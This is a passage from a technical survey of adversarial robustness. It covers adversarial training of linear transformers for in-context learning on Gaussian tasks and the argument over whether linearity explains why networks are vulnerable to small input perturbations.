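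In the one-ReLU example with a last-layer weight of 1, the slope never exceeds 10, so an input change of 0.2 moves the feature by at most 2. At x = 0, a feature-space adversary with a radius of 2 can raise the output from 0 to 2, but a real attack on the input can raise it only to 1.

The equivalence is useful only if the layers before the last one stay frozen. If they are trained too, their features can all grow by a factor of 10 while the last layer's weights shrink by the same factor. The network's predictions and its sensitivity to input changes stay the same, but the penalty falls to a tenth.

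Kumano's linear transformers keep an exact linear structure in the input. A transformer, the kind of network behind large language models, processes a sequence of items using attention layers, which let each item use information from the others. Kumano's version drops the nonlinear functions in normal attention. The model receives N labelled examples of a new task, followed by a query to classify. It must infer the task from the examples without changing its parameters, which is called in-context learning.

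The labelled examples are processed independently of the query, so the output is a linear function of the query, with weights that depend on the examples. If an adversary can change only the query, the strongest attack within l2 radius t lowers the score by exactly t times the l2 norm of those weights. Training on many tasks against this attack puts the norm inside the loss, as in any linear classifier with a per-example attack budget.

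The tasks are pairs of Gaussian classes with means ±μ and a shared covariance Σ, rotated at random for each task. For such classes, the most robust weights, up to the rotation, are

(Σ + τI)⁻¹μ, where τ solves τ‖(Σ + τI)⁻¹μ‖_2 = t

This determines the ridge-like constant, which grows with the strength of the attack. In the earlier example of two features with different variances, τ is about 0.21 for t = 0.2, and the weights are in the ratio 1 to 0.57. The robust error is 20.4%, slightly lower than the 21.2% for a classifier that uses only the first feature.

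Kumano proves that an adversarially trained linear transformer with enough layers can reach the lowest possible robust error on tasks it has never seen. With the best parameters, its excess error shrinks as 1/N. Ordinary training doesn't reach the lowest robust error, even with unlimited tasks and examples. The model needs at least as many layers as there are distinct variances in Σ along which the classes differ, which is two in the example. This is because the weights must combine μ, Σμ, Σ²μ and so on to reproduce the inverse matrix, and a deeper model can use more of these terms.

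All tasks share μ and Σ, so the model learns them in training, and only the rotation differs between tasks. Requiring the model to be linear in its query also doesn't hurt its performance here, because the best classifier for these tasks is linear. The theorem is therefore good evidence that robustness can carry over to new tasks, but it doesn't cover ordinary transformers, which are nonlinear in the query.

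### Does vulnerability require nonlinearity?

Goodfellow and colleagues argued in 2014 that linear behaviour is enough for tiny changes to fool image classifiers, whereas an early, natural suspicion was that the networks were too nonlinear. Changing each of d features by ε can shift a linear score by ε‖w‖_1, which grows in proportion to d if the weights keep the same average size.

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues correct the shift's growth rate to √d, which they prove for a wide class of ReLU networks with random starting weights, almost regardless of how the layers are connected. Networks normally start training with weights of variance about 1/d, which keeps the signal from growing from layer to layer. A typical weight then has size 1/√d, so the shift, summed over d inputs, grows as √d. With 10,000 inputs and ε = 0.01, an attack shifts such a neuron by about 0.8, while the neuron's output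 typically has size 1 if the inputs do.

Tests after training used CIFAR-10 images enlarged from 32 to 256 pixels per side by copying pixels. The average l1 norm of the gradient still grew as √d, and so did vulnerability, while clean accuracy didn't change. Strong adversarial training removed this growth.

A linear model suggests a cause of the growth. Splitting a pixel's weight equally among its copies gives the same predictions and the same l1 norm, so more pixels need not make the model more vulnerable. But gradient descent changes the weights of identical copies by the same amount, so random differences between their starting weights remain. These differences have no effect on ordinary enlarged images, where the copies are equal, but an attacker can exploit them by changing the copies separately. The networks weren't linear, so this is only a conjecture. It fits another finding by Simon-Gabriel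 and colleagues, that during training the gradient norms fell on the training images but rose on the test images.

The linear analysis also suggests that one perturbation should work on many inputs to a network, since the worst direction for a linear model depends only on w and the label. Hein and Andriushchenko cite work that found such universal perturbations for neural networks, each of which changes the predicted label of most images. Roth and colleagues found that the worst perturbations for an input line up with the leading singular vectors of the Jacobian at that input, but in a network these vectors can differ between inputs.

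The argument is right that vulnerability doesn't require nonlinearity, as the Gaussian examples show. But it doesn't explain why ordinary training doesn't make a network flat around the data, even though a network, unlike a linear model, can be flat there.

It also does not follow that making a network less linear would make it more robust. In Roth and colleagues' experiments, the adversarially trained networks were much closer to linear around the data than the ordinary ones and had smaller slopes.
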